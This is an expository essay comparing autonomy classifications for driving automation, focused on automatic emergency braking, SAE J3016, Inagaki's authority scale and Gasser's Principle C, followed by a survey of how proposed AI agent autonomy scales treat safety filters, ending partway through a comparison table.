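Whoever was right, the dispute is good evidence for including brief interventions on the scale. Regulators were deciding how much authority to give a machine over a car's brakes, and J3016's levels would not have helped them describe that authority.

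### Where AEB falls on the ten-level scale

The table gives the scale in its later wording, as in Inagaki (2016), and includes level 6.5, which he and his colleagues added in 1998. The last column applies the scale to a car that may need to brake for an obstacle.

| Level | What the computer does | Equivalent in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A car with no collision sensors |
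| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | – |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | – |
| 4 | Suggests one action | A collision warning |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Extra force after the driver presses the brake (roughly) |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | A warning early enough to react to, then braking |
| 6.5 | Announces the action, then acts | A warning too late to react to, then braking |
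| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Braking without prior warning |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | – |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | – |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | – |

In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its AEB must trigger 29 m away. The system first warns the driver. The warning amounts to a single suggestion, to brake, which the driver can ignore, so the system is at level 4.

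If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds force. This is hard to place on the scale because pressing the pedal looks like approval, which suggests level 5, but the driver approved of braking without approving any particular force.

The system brakes without approval if the driver does nothing, so it is above level 5. It is at level 6 if the driver has a real chance to refuse before braking starts, and at 6.5 if not. Suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to hear the warning, understand it and respond. The car covers 30 m in that time, so the warning must come at least 59 m from the obstacle, almost three seconds before impact. If the warning comes at 49 m, the system brakes one second later, half a second before the driver can respond. The driver can still override the braking but can't prevent it from starting, so the system is at level 6.5.

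An earlier warning would give the driver a real chance to veto the braking, but it would also sound for more obstacles that the driver was about to steer around. Aircraft designers often have more time to work with. The automatic descent systems on some airliners are clearly at level 6, because they respond to a loss of cabin pressure with a warning and a countdown, and start the descent only if the crew neither cancels it nor takes control.

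Now suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. There is no time for a useful warning, so the system brakes at once and the driver finds out by feeling the seat belt pull, which makes this level 7. Stability control is usually at level 7 too, since it corrects the skid and the driver learns of it from a dashboard light.

AEB goes no higher than level 7, because levels 8 and 9 are about how little the computer tells the human, and drivers notice an emergency stop. The scale gives little indication of whether the driver can cancel the braking once it has begun. Inagaki distinguishes "soft protection", which the driver can override, from "hard protection", which the driver cannot. He notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may not prevent every error. Both kinds are at level 7 if they brake without warning.

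### One action or a continuing task

AEB thus reaches level 6 or 7 on the 10-level authority scale, while J3016 leaves it at the bottom or off the scale. SAE's supporters can reply that an authority scale grades who decides on one action, while J3016 grades who performs a task that continues throughout the journey.

Suppose a driver sets off at two o'clock and arrives at three, and AEB stops the car once, at twenty past two. Neither scale is wrong, because the decision to brake was automated and the driver was driving for the whole hour, at least in the sense of having the job.

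The table compares six systems. The authority column grades the decision to warn, brake or change speed, not the decision to switch the system on.

| System | US levels, 2013 | Chinese levels, 2021 | SAE J3016 | Authority scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | 0 | 0 | None above 0 | 4 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 1 | 0 | None above 0 | 6 to 7 |
| Electronic stability control | 1 | Outside the scale | None above 0 | 7 |
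| Conventional cruise control | 1 | Outside the scale | None above 0 | About 7 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 7 |
| Driverless shuttle on a fixed course | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 or above |

The authority column would be nearly useless to the person in the driver's seat. AEB and a driverless shuttle get similar grades because both brake without anyone's approval, even though only the shuttle can run without a driver. J3016 is better for deciding whether a car needs a driver, or for telling people whether they may stop watching the road.

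Authority scales are good for designing and judging a single intervention. An engineer using one must specify whether the system warns first, how long the driver has to refuse, and what happens if the driver does nothing. After a crash, the scales help an investigator describe whether the driver or the system decided to brake.

The ten-level scale is useful even for features that do have an SAE level. For example, when a Level 3 system asks the driver to take over, it could switch off after a set time regardless of the response, or keep control until the driver has taken over. The first design may leave nobody in control of the car. The two designs divide authority over the handover differently, and an engineer can use the scale to compare them.

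Each number applies to only one decision, so adaptive cruise control is at level 1 for choosing the set speed, which it leaves entirely to the driver, and at about level 7 for each adjustment. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models like this scale may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The inclusive argument is therefore a strong reason to grade AEB's authority somewhere, but a much weaker reason to put that grade on the same scale as the division of driving between human and system. NHTSA used one scale for both, and its Level 1 covered both a momentary skid correction and hours of automatic speed control. China's scale avoids that problem by keeping emergency braking at Level 0. But it gives the same level to a system that only beeps and a system that takes over the brakes, so it doesn't record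 the difference that made AEB seem worth including.

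## The case for a separate classification of brief interventions

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published the levels that SAE adapted for J3016. Tom Gasser, their lead author, later helped design a second set of levels for functions that the first set leaves out. This approach puts automatic emergency braking (AEB) in a separate category from sustained automation.

*Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS* (Gasser, Frey and colleagues, 2017) described the framework after a project with German carmakers funded by the federal economics ministry. *The Principles of Operation Framework* (Shi, Gasser and colleagues, 2020) presented it again in an SAE journal, using SAE's word "sustained" instead of "continuous". The same three main categories appear in *Classification of Automated Driving Functions*, a handbook chapter by Shi and Gasser (2026).

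### Three principles of operation

The framework first sorts functions by how they affect the car's movement, which Gasser calls their principle of operation.

Principle A covers functions that inform or warn, such as a speed-limit display, a drowsiness alert or a collision warning. They affect the car's movement only if the driver responds. Principle B covers functions that continuously perform at least part of the driving. These are SAE's Levels 1 to 5, for which Gasser and colleagues refer readers to J3016. Principle C covers functions, including AEB, that temporarily take direct control when an accident is likely.

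The categories apply to individual functions, and one product may combine functions from several categories. In the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, the warning falls under Principle A and the braking under Principle C, although both are part of a single AEB system.

Despite the word "comprehensive" in its title, the 2017 paper leaves out at least one important brief intervention, electronic stability control. The paper divides driving into navigation (choosing a route), guidance (choosing a path and speed) and stabilisation (keeping the car to them). It covers only guidance, while electronic stability control works on stabilisation. Gasser and colleagues accept that someone could extend their approach to include it.

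### The levels within Principle C

Each intervention has a level that depends on two things: the kind of hazard and how much the function takes over.

A hazard is abstract if the driver is not behaving as expected, or has stopped responding, but no collision is imminent, as when a car drifts out of its lane on an empty road. A hazard is concrete if a collision is imminent and only immediate action can prevent it or make it less severe. The letters α, β and γ show how much the function takes over.

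| Level | What the function does | Example with an abstract hazard | Example with a concrete hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Corrects or strengthens the driver's control | Steering a drifting car back into its lane, or slowing a speeding car to the limit | Adding force when the driver brakes or swerves |
| β | Acts in the driver's place, with limited abilities or for a moment | Bringing an unresponsive driver's car to a stop while relying on other road users to cooperate | AEB, after which the driver must take over at once |
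| γ | Takes complete control | Driving an unresponsive driver's car to a safe stop, or for as long as necessary | Avoiding a collision, then managing the return of control to the driver |

AEB operates at level α when the driver brakes too gently and the system adds force, and at level β when the driver does nothing and the system brakes alone.

Gasser and colleagues give no example of a product at level γ with a concrete hazard. A hypothetical one could act when a child runs out too close for braking alone to help. The car would swerve into an empty lane, straighten up and keep steering until the driver had a firm hold of the wheel. If the driver never responded, the hazard would become abstract and the car would stop itself.

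These levels record something different from the ten-level authority scale, which separates AEB that gives the driver time to refuse from AEB that brakes without warning. Both are at level β here. Gasser and colleagues expect designers to let the driver override any Principle C function, though they accept that drivers in an emergency will usually be too slow to do so.

### Inconsistency and invisibility

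The first argument for a separate classification is that putting AEB on SAE's scale would be inconsistent. SAE's levels are based on which of the driver's duties the machine has taken over. AEB automates one task intensively, but only occasionally. It needs no help from the driver during its 2.5 seconds of braking, unlike a Level 2 system, but the rest of the time it controls less than a Level 1 system does, so no single level describes it. People who tried to fit such functions onto the scale usually chose Level 1, and Gasser and colleagues object that this treats a discontinuous function as if it were continuous.

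This is a good argument against giving AEB an SAE level, and SAE agrees with the conclusion. But it doesn't show that AEB needs levels of its own, because leaving AEB unclassified would also remove the inconsistency.

Shi and colleagues' second argument, meant to fill that gap, is that functions without a level become less visible in the wider discussion of automated driving, which is unsatisfactory given how much these functions affect safety. If journalists, buyers and lawmakers discuss automation by level, they may overlook a function that has none.

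It is hard to tell how much visibility AEB has lost. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found SAE's levels in news stories and carmakers' publicity, but not in the owner's manuals it examined. The paper also puts "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1, although J3016 excludes it. It describes the system as keeping the car centred in its lane, which fits lane centring instead. Shi co-wrote the paper, so even specialists in classification can blur the line between a brief intervention and a sustained one.

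However, the lack of a level to advertise has evidently not stopped AEB from becoming almost universal on new American cars. The visibility argument is more convincing for laws and statistics, which can leave out a function when their scope is defined by SAE level.

### What SAE took from the framework

SAE adopted the three principles in clause 8.13 of the 2021 edition of J3016, which cites the 2020 paper by Shi and colleagues. Principle A covers status alerts and warnings, Principle B covers sustained driving automation, and Principle C covers crash avoidance interventions such as AEB. SAE limits its taxonomy to Principle B, excluding warnings because they do not directly affect the car's motion and interventions because they are not sustained.

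SAE left out the levels α, β and γ, so readers of J3016 can learn that AEB belongs to a recognised category, but not how it differs from a system that merely strengthens the driver's braking. Recognising the category without its levels fully resolves the inconsistency but only partly resolves the invisibility.

SAE also describes Principle C more narrowly than the German group that devised it. SAE's version, in clause 8.13, covers "momentary, intermittent" control of the vehicle's motion. Gasser and colleagues require only that the intervention be temporary, and their category includes functions that may drive the car for much longer than AEB does.

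### Emergency stops when the driver cannot drive

Emergency-stop assistance is the clearest example of a longer intervention. It is for a driver who has a seizure, faints or falls asleep. When the car detects that the driver has stopped steering or using the pedals, it tries to get a response, typically with sounds and sometimes a jolt of the brakes. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down, switches on the hazard lights and stops, either in its lane or, in more capable versions, on the hard shoulder.

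Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the system takes over the steering. The system holds the lane for 10 seconds while it tries to rouse the driver, then brakes gently at 2 m/s². The braking takes 30 / 2 = 15 s and 30² / (2 × 2) = 225 m. In total, the system controls the car for 25 seconds and 525 metres, about ten times as long as the AEB intervention in the earlier example.

In that time the road may bend, a lorry may pull in ahead and the traffic may slow. A system that handles all this seems to meet SAE's definition of "sustained". It also operates for twice as long as the twelve-second overtaking manoeuvre in the earlier example, which SAE would put at Level 3.

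The German framework classifies emergency-stop assistance under Principle C because it responds to a hazard and is meant to end it. A version with only a limited view of the traffic is at level β, and one that takes over completely is at level γ. Gasser and colleagues concede that level γ differs from SAE's Levels 4 and 5 only in its objective, which is to reach a state of minimum risk when the driver is known to be unavailable.

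The framework is weakest where it separates functions by their designers' aims. Two functions could steer, brake and monitor the road in exactly the same way, yet one would fall under Principle B and the other under Principle C. SAE's test ignores purpose, so it gives less support for this distinction.

SAE International also excludes a similar case from its taxonomy. A Level 3 car may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane if the person in the car ignores a request to take over. SAE excludes this strategy because it happens after the automated driving system has disengaged, regardless of how long the stop takes.

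An emergency-stop system's effect on the driver's role is also less clear than AEB's. SAE bases roles on design, so an unconscious driver could still count as the driver. But the system's designers expect the driver to do nothing, at least until the driver recovers. The system exists because the driver can no longer drive, so it would be strange to say that its intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged.

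*Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a study for BASt by Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues, treats systems that bring a car to a safe stop as Principle C functions. It concludes that the driver is not legally responsible for what the car does during the stop, because the driver is incapable of acting. This may change if the driver recovers while the car is still moving.

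Meyna and colleagues also find that the same kind of stop has a different legal standing at different SAE levels. At Levels 0 to 2, it is an extra that makes traffic safer, whereas at Levels 3 and 4 it makes up for a danger that the automation created by allowing the driver to stop paying attention. They therefore think that manufacturers must provide it at Levels 3 and 4, and that the law should tolerate fewer limitations in it there. A lawyer thus needs Principle C to describe what the function does and the SAE level to work out the manufacturer's obligations.

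### Performance rules for AEB

SAE's levels exclude AEB, but American and international regulators have both written detailed performance rules for it. Neither set of rules depends on an SAE level.

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 and amended that November. It requires new light vehicles to have a collision warning, AEB for vehicles ahead and AEB for pedestrians. In the German terms, the warning is a Principle A function and the two AEB functions are Principle C.

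The international rule is UN Regulation No. 152, which came into force in January 2020 and covers cars and small vans. The European Union applies UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. The table compares the US standard with the requirements the UN regulation introduced.

| | US standard No. 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | Up to 90 mph | 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph) |
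| Speeds at which AEB must work for a pedestrian | Up to 45 mph | 20 to 60 km/h (12 to 37 mph) |
| Highest test speed at which the car must avoid a stationary car | 50 mph if the driver does nothing, 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently | About 40 km/h (25 mph) |

The 90 mph and 45 mph figures, which Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, are speeds at which the system must still intervene, though it need not avoid a collision. The two US test speeds for a stationary car match two of the German levels. At 50 mph the system must replace the driver's braking, as at level β, and at 62 mph it may add to the driver's braking, as at level α.

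The two rules differ by more than their speeds suggest, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A car at 62 mph (about 100 km/h) has (100 / 40)² = 6.25 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 40 km/h, so it needs 6.25 times the distance to stop with the same braking force. Above 40 km/h, the UN regulation allowed some collisions if the car had slowed enough. For example, a car that started at 60 km/h could still hit a stationary car at 35 km/h, with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

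EU law made automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead compulsory on all new cars from July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists from July 2026.

American carmakers still have years to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard, and the Trump administration froze it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) described carmakers as uncertain about whether, when and in what form it would apply.

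NHTSA's proposed two-year delay would keep the standard and apply to both large and small carmakers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Until the agency adopts the change, the deadlines remain September 2029 for large carmakers and September 2030 for small ones. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) criticised the delay as unnecessary and dangerous for road users.

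### How well AEB works

AEB prevents a large share of rear-end collisions, although the exact figure is uncertain. The best American estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. In January 2025, it estimated that AEB combined with a collision warning reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9%.

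The researchers matched carmakers' records of which vehicles had the equipment with police crash reports. They compared crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AEB should not affect. The second kind indicates how exposed the car was to traffic. A simple count of crashes per car would not account for this exposure, which varies because some cars cover more miles or spend more time in heavy traffic.

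For example, suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 51 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 49%.

The comparison assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is hit from behind, but a car that brakes hard without good reason may well cause such a crash. Suppose AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 44%, from 100 to 56, but raised crashes from behind by 10%, from 100 to 110. The ratio would be 56 / 110 = 0.51, and the estimated reduction would again be 49%. The estimate would overstate AEB's benefit because AEB had caused more crashes from behind.

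The figure also combines the effects of the warning and the braking. Some crashes were probably avoided because the driver heard the warning and braked in time, so part of the effect is due to Principle A. Still, an effect of this size supports Shi and Gasser's view that interventions are too important to leave out of a description of vehicle automation.

### What the crash reports leave out

US crash reporting is a good example of the invisibility that Shi and Gasser worry about. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automation. The order, as amended in June 2025, covers a crash only if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (ADS) was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets further conditions, such as a serious injury, so an AEB intervention alone does not trigger a report.

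Suppose AEB mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in two identical cars on the same motorway. Each car brakes hard, and a lorry hits it from behind, putting the car's driver in hospital. The first driver was driving by hand, so the order doesn't require the manufacturer to report the crash. The second had lane centring and adaptive cruise control switched on, which makes Level 2, so the manufacturer must report that crash, even though AEB made the same mistake in both cars.

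Nobody could use these reports to work out how often AEB causes crashes, because they leave out cases in which a person was driving by hand. Drivers can also complain to NHTSA, and carmakers must send it early-warning data on deaths, injuries and complaints, with a category for systems that prevent forward collisions. But neither source gives as prompt an account of individual crashes. When NHTSA proposed the new AEB deadline, it had to ask the public and the industry for data on false braking.

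J3016 only partly explains this gap. NHTSA chose to define its order by SAE level and could have added AEB by name, but it had a reason to keep the order narrow. Almost every new car has AEB, so a rule that applied to every crash in which the system was on standby would cover a large share of crashes in new cars. A workable rule would have to be limited to crashes in which AEB had braked, or perhaps should have. Principle C provides a term that regulators could use for such events.

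### One scale or several

The main practical objection to a separate classification is that people already struggle with one scale. Gasser and colleagues describe three types of information and warning under Principle A, SAE has five levels under Principle B, and Principle C has three levels for each of two kinds of hazard. That makes 14 categories, some labelled with Greek letters, and a driver might encounter several of them on one journey.

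Some evidence suggests that SAE's levels are confusing on their own. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was then on sale in Europe. They also point to carmakers who advertise "Level 2+", which SAE does not define, and to people who treat the levels as a ranking, which SAE does not intend.

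Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend a detailed classification with more dimensions for experts. After a workshop with seven specialists from universities, government bodies and the car industry, they concluded that a single scale mixes up what a system can do with what the human must do. For the public, they suggest a few simple driving modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They compare this split with biology, where most people can call a small cat *Felis* and only a specialist needs to know the species.

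A workshop of seven people is weak evidence, and the two dimensions they recommend do not include brief interventions. Their public modes would not make AEB more visible to buyers either, because cars with and without it would both be in manual driving.

Safety ratings could be one way to present the classification to buyers. According to Gasser and colleagues, a working group at Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, accepted the German structure as a basis for its requirements on warnings and interventions. Buyers can understand the resulting rating without knowing technical terms such as Principle C.

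The full framework therefore has too many categories to present to drivers, but this should not stop engineers and regulators from using it. They already have to specify when AEB must brake, how hard and for what, and they would still have to do so under a single scale. Their harder problem is deciding where Principle C stops applying, since a long emergency stop can involve the same driving that a Level 4 system does.

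## How AI agent autonomy scales treat safety filters

AI agents have no standard autonomy scale comparable to J3016. Researchers, companies and industry bodies proposed several scales in 2025 and 2026, many of which borrow from the driving levels. Even the word "agent" has no accepted definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents.

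Few of the scales address how a safety filter affects an agent's level, so its effect depends on how each scale defines autonomy. The shop owner's agent is a useful test because its card-number filter works without her knowledge. A filter that stopped and asked her what to do would be an easier case, because it would involve a person in the work again, and most of the scales would take that into account.

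### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

- L1, operator: the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
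- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or wants approval for a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". As in J3016, the level depends on the design, not on what people actually do. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. A safety filter requests nothing, so it is not a user, and when it blocks an email, that does not count as user involvement. If a shop's agent contacts the owner only when it needs a password, it is at L4 with or without the filter. An L5 agent would drop to L4 only if the filter began asking the owner for approval.

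Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. A filter that blocks some of an agent's actions arguably reduces the agent's agency but not its autonomy.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank interface, proposes five levels for lawyers to use when deciding who is liable for harm caused by an agent, by analogy with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. As an agent gains autonomy, "significantly limiting user control", responsibility shifts towards developers. A filter installed by the developer doesn't give the user more control, so it shouldn't change the level on this scale either. It could still matter in court as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable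 care.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses Feng's levels, as part of a broader risk assessment. An assessor picks a level from L1 to L5 and then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, which again include autonomy. The criterion for that dimension is "Level of human supervision", so a safety filter doesn't count. The criterion matters because a score of 3 means "no real-time oversight", and a filter could otherwise be taken for real-time oversight.

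### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would send an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. Other developers and other agents could then check the certificate before working with the agent.

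Each certificate would cover one operating environment and one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools. A change to either could invalidate it, because the agent might then interact with its user differently. The developer would have to apply again, though a minor change might be approved faster.

It is unclear whether the specifications include safety filters. If they do, a developer who turns on a filter must renew the certificate, probably at the same level. If they don't, a developer could remove a filter after certification and keep the certificate.

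The proposed test for assigning levels complicates this. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is assigned L5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise, a user gives more help in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, until the agent passes, and its level depends on how much help it needed.

Suppose the pass mark is 90 tasks out of 100 and an agent completes 94 alone, which puts it at L5. The developer then adds a filter that wrongly blocks 8 of those 94 tasks unless a user approves them. The agent now completes 86 alone and fails the first round. In the second round, the user approves the blocked actions and the agent completes 94 tasks again, which puts it at L4. A filter that blocked only real hazards would have left it at L5. The measured level therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a filter raises, although false alarms are not part of the definition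 of autonomy.

### Scales that count other kinds of control

The scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) follows the driving levels more closely. It runs from A.0, where the agent depends entirely on its principal (the person or people it acts for), to A.5, full autonomy. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take control at any time, at A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo driverless car at A.4.

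They define autonomy as the capacity to act "without external direction or control". This control usually comes from people, but they add that it could come from "another AI system or control mechanism". A safety filter is a control mechanism in any ordinary sense, so by this definition it makes an agent less autonomous.

Their levels only partly reflect this. The descriptions of A.0 to A.4 concern what the principal does, so adding a filter doesn't affect whether an agent fits them. But an A.5 agent must perform all tasks "without oversight or control", and an agent with a filter is under some control. Read literally, the A.5 description excludes that agent. The agent would presumably be classed as A.4 instead, which fits badly if no human is overseeing it.

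Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also recommend overrides as a response to high autonomy, suggesting that A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring and override protocols. This works only if an agent's level is set before overrides are considered. If installing an override lowered the level, an agent that met the requirement would no longer be subject to it. The sensible reading is that overrides don't change an agent's level up to A.4, and that the wording of A.5 is broader than it needs to be.

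A filter could instead affect a separate dimension, efficacy, which grades from E.0 to E.5 how much an agent can change its environment. An agent that acts on the world through human intermediaries is at E.3 if it can cause substantial change and at E.2 if its impact is minor. A filter that blocked all of the agent's more consequential actions could therefore move it from E.3 to E.2 without changing its autonomy.

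*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead scores autonomy by reading the code that runs the agent. It rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher: what actions the agent can take, what environment it runs in, how its parts interact, how often it consults a human, and how easily people can see what it is doing. In a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Seven never consulted a user, and seven ran in an unconstrained environment.

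None of the five attributes specifically covers filters, so the card-number filter would probably leave the score unchanged, but some other restrictions would lower it. Running the agent in a container, which stops it from directly altering the host computer, reduces the environment score from "higher" to "middle", and limits on internet access, memory and computing power reduce it to "lower". A cap on exchanges between agents also reduces a score, because it bounds their interaction.

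Cihon and colleagues therefore treat restrictions differently depending on how a developer builds them. Suppose the shop owner wants to stop customer data from leaving the business. If her developer cuts off the agent's internet access, its environment score falls. If the developer instead adds a classifier that checks each outgoing message, no score clearly changes, even if the classifier stops the same leaks. This makes some sense, since the internet cutoff is always in force and the classifier acts only when something goes wrong. But code reviewers may struggle to apply the distinction. The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.30 on what actions an agent could take.

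### Filters as a condition of the level

Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, addresses filters more directly. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches six levels modelled on J3016. At Level 0 the system only informs people, at Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent decides within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything larger to a person. Level 4 agents work with minimal supervision, and Level 5 agents can set their own goals. Reavis thinks no company should deploy Level 5 today.

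Reavis writes that "technical enforcement is what makes autonomy levels real." Level 3 agents need something to enforce their boundaries, and Reavis suggests a "boundary enforcement layer" that checks each proposed action and then permits it, blocks it or sends it to a person. This layer is a safety filter, and it is part of what makes the agent Level 3.

The effect of adding a filter then depends on the agent's starting level. A Level 4 agent has no narrow boundaries, so it moves down to Level 3 if a developer confines it to a short list of permitted actions and has it refer everything else to a person. A Level 1 agent moves up to Level 3 if its owner stops approving each action and relies on enforced boundaries. The card-number filter would probably not change either agent's level, because one prohibition hardly defines the scope of an agent's work.

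Reavis also asks whether an agent should drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 when a monitor detects an anomaly. A brief automatic intervention would then change the level, which AEB never does under J3016. Unlike AEB, the drop would require a person to start approving each action until the anomaly has passed.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016 for company information systems and likewise builds restrictions into its levels, which run from 0 to 4. A Level 3 system must escalate anything outside its domain. A Level 4 system may also take high-stakes actions, but only within a bounded domain, and every action must satisfy a "reversibility invariant". Instead of reaching a minimal risk condition, as a car would, the system rolls back to a stable state. Adding a filter would not by itself raise a system to Level 4, but a developer might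 need one to meet that level's conditions.

### How a filter can raise the permitted level

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), offers another way to think about filters. It gives each agent a capability level (C1 to C5), which describes what the agent can do, and an allowed level (A1 to A5), which describes what the company lets it do. At A1, people do the work themselves and call on the agent. They take its advice at A2, supervise its actions at A3, set goals and guardrails in advance at A4, and set only general policies at A5.

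An assessor first determines the capability level, which sets a ceiling on the allowed level, and then asks whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the assessor chooses a lower allowed level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system. The assessor considers "mitigation mechanisms", among other things, when judging the risk, so a good filter can raise the allowed level. The filter should not change the capability level, which is independent of company policy. If the shop's agent is capable of C4 work, for example, the owner might supervise it at A3 until she has a reliable filter and then let it run at A4.

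A system with a safety filter does not always move to a higher autonomy level. One of the company's systems helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year, under the principle "AI reasons, guardrails verify, human decides". It has C3 capability, but the company keeps it at A2 because a wrong decision about underground equipment is hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues expect that some of its more reversible tasks could move towards A3 as the verification tools improve.

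The other system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has C4 capability and operates at A3, with safeguards that include a limit on how many times it can repeat a loop. Zheng and colleagues count this limit among the controls that sustain supervised operation at A3. Cihon and colleagues treat a similar limit as making an agent less autonomous. The two views are compatible, because a company may be willing to supervise an agent less closely if the agent can do less on its own. But someone who heard only that "the guardrail changed the autonomy level" would not know whether the level rose or fell.

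### Filters recorded beside the level

ARC deals with filters mainly after it has assessed the agent. The twelve scores and the autonomy level place the agent in one of three risk tiers, each with recommended controls. Tier 2 controls include behaviour boundaries and a kill switch, and Tier 3 adds measures such as outside validation. Any score of 3 or an autonomy level of L5 puts an agent in Tier 3, so an L5 agent stays there however strict its filter is.

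For other agents, a filter might affect the tier through dimensions other than autonomy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tool-using agent at L3 with a total score of 25, an average of 25 / 12 = 2.08. It scores 3 for its reach into outside systems and 3 for the number of ways data can get out. If a filter reduced the data score to 2, the average would fall to 2.00, but the agent would stay in Tier 3 because of its reach. If the developer also confined the agent to internal systems, it would fall to Tier 2.

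This could lead to a loop in which an agent's high tier requires a filter, the filter lowers the tier, and the lower tier no longer requires the filter. Risk managers usually avoid this by scoring the risk before controls separately from the risk after them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates autonomy from filters more clearly. It documents 30 widely used agents, with 45 pieces of information on each. It lists autonomy levels, approval requirements and emergency stops, which a person triggers, under "autonomy & control", and guardrails, which act automatically, under "safety & evaluation".

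The index also shows that recording filters separately makes missing information obvious but doesn't make developers supply it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 227 of 1,350 entries overall (17%).

Singapore's government makes a similar separation in its framework for AI agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as limiting risks in advance, keeping humans accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises companies following the framework to consider an agent's autonomy as one of several risk factors, including its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible.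 A company therefore uses autonomy to assess the risk and technical controls as part of its response.

### The scales side by side

The last column gives the effect of adding a filter that blocks some actions without consulting anyone.

| Scale | Levels | What it grades | Deciding words | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 to L5 | The user's role | "designed to operate without user involvement" | None |
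| interface | Five | User control, to help decide liability | "significantly limiting user control" | None |
| Liu and colleagues (ARC) | L1 to L5, plus a score of 1 to 3 | Human supervision | "Level of human supervision" | None on autonomy, though it may lower other risk scores |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0 to A.5 | Freedom from outside control | "without oversight or control" | None up to A.4, but rules out A.5 |
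| Cihon and colleagues | Lower, middle or higher on five attributes | Possible impact and oversight | "limits on internet access, memory, and compute" | Usually none, but fixed limits lower the score |
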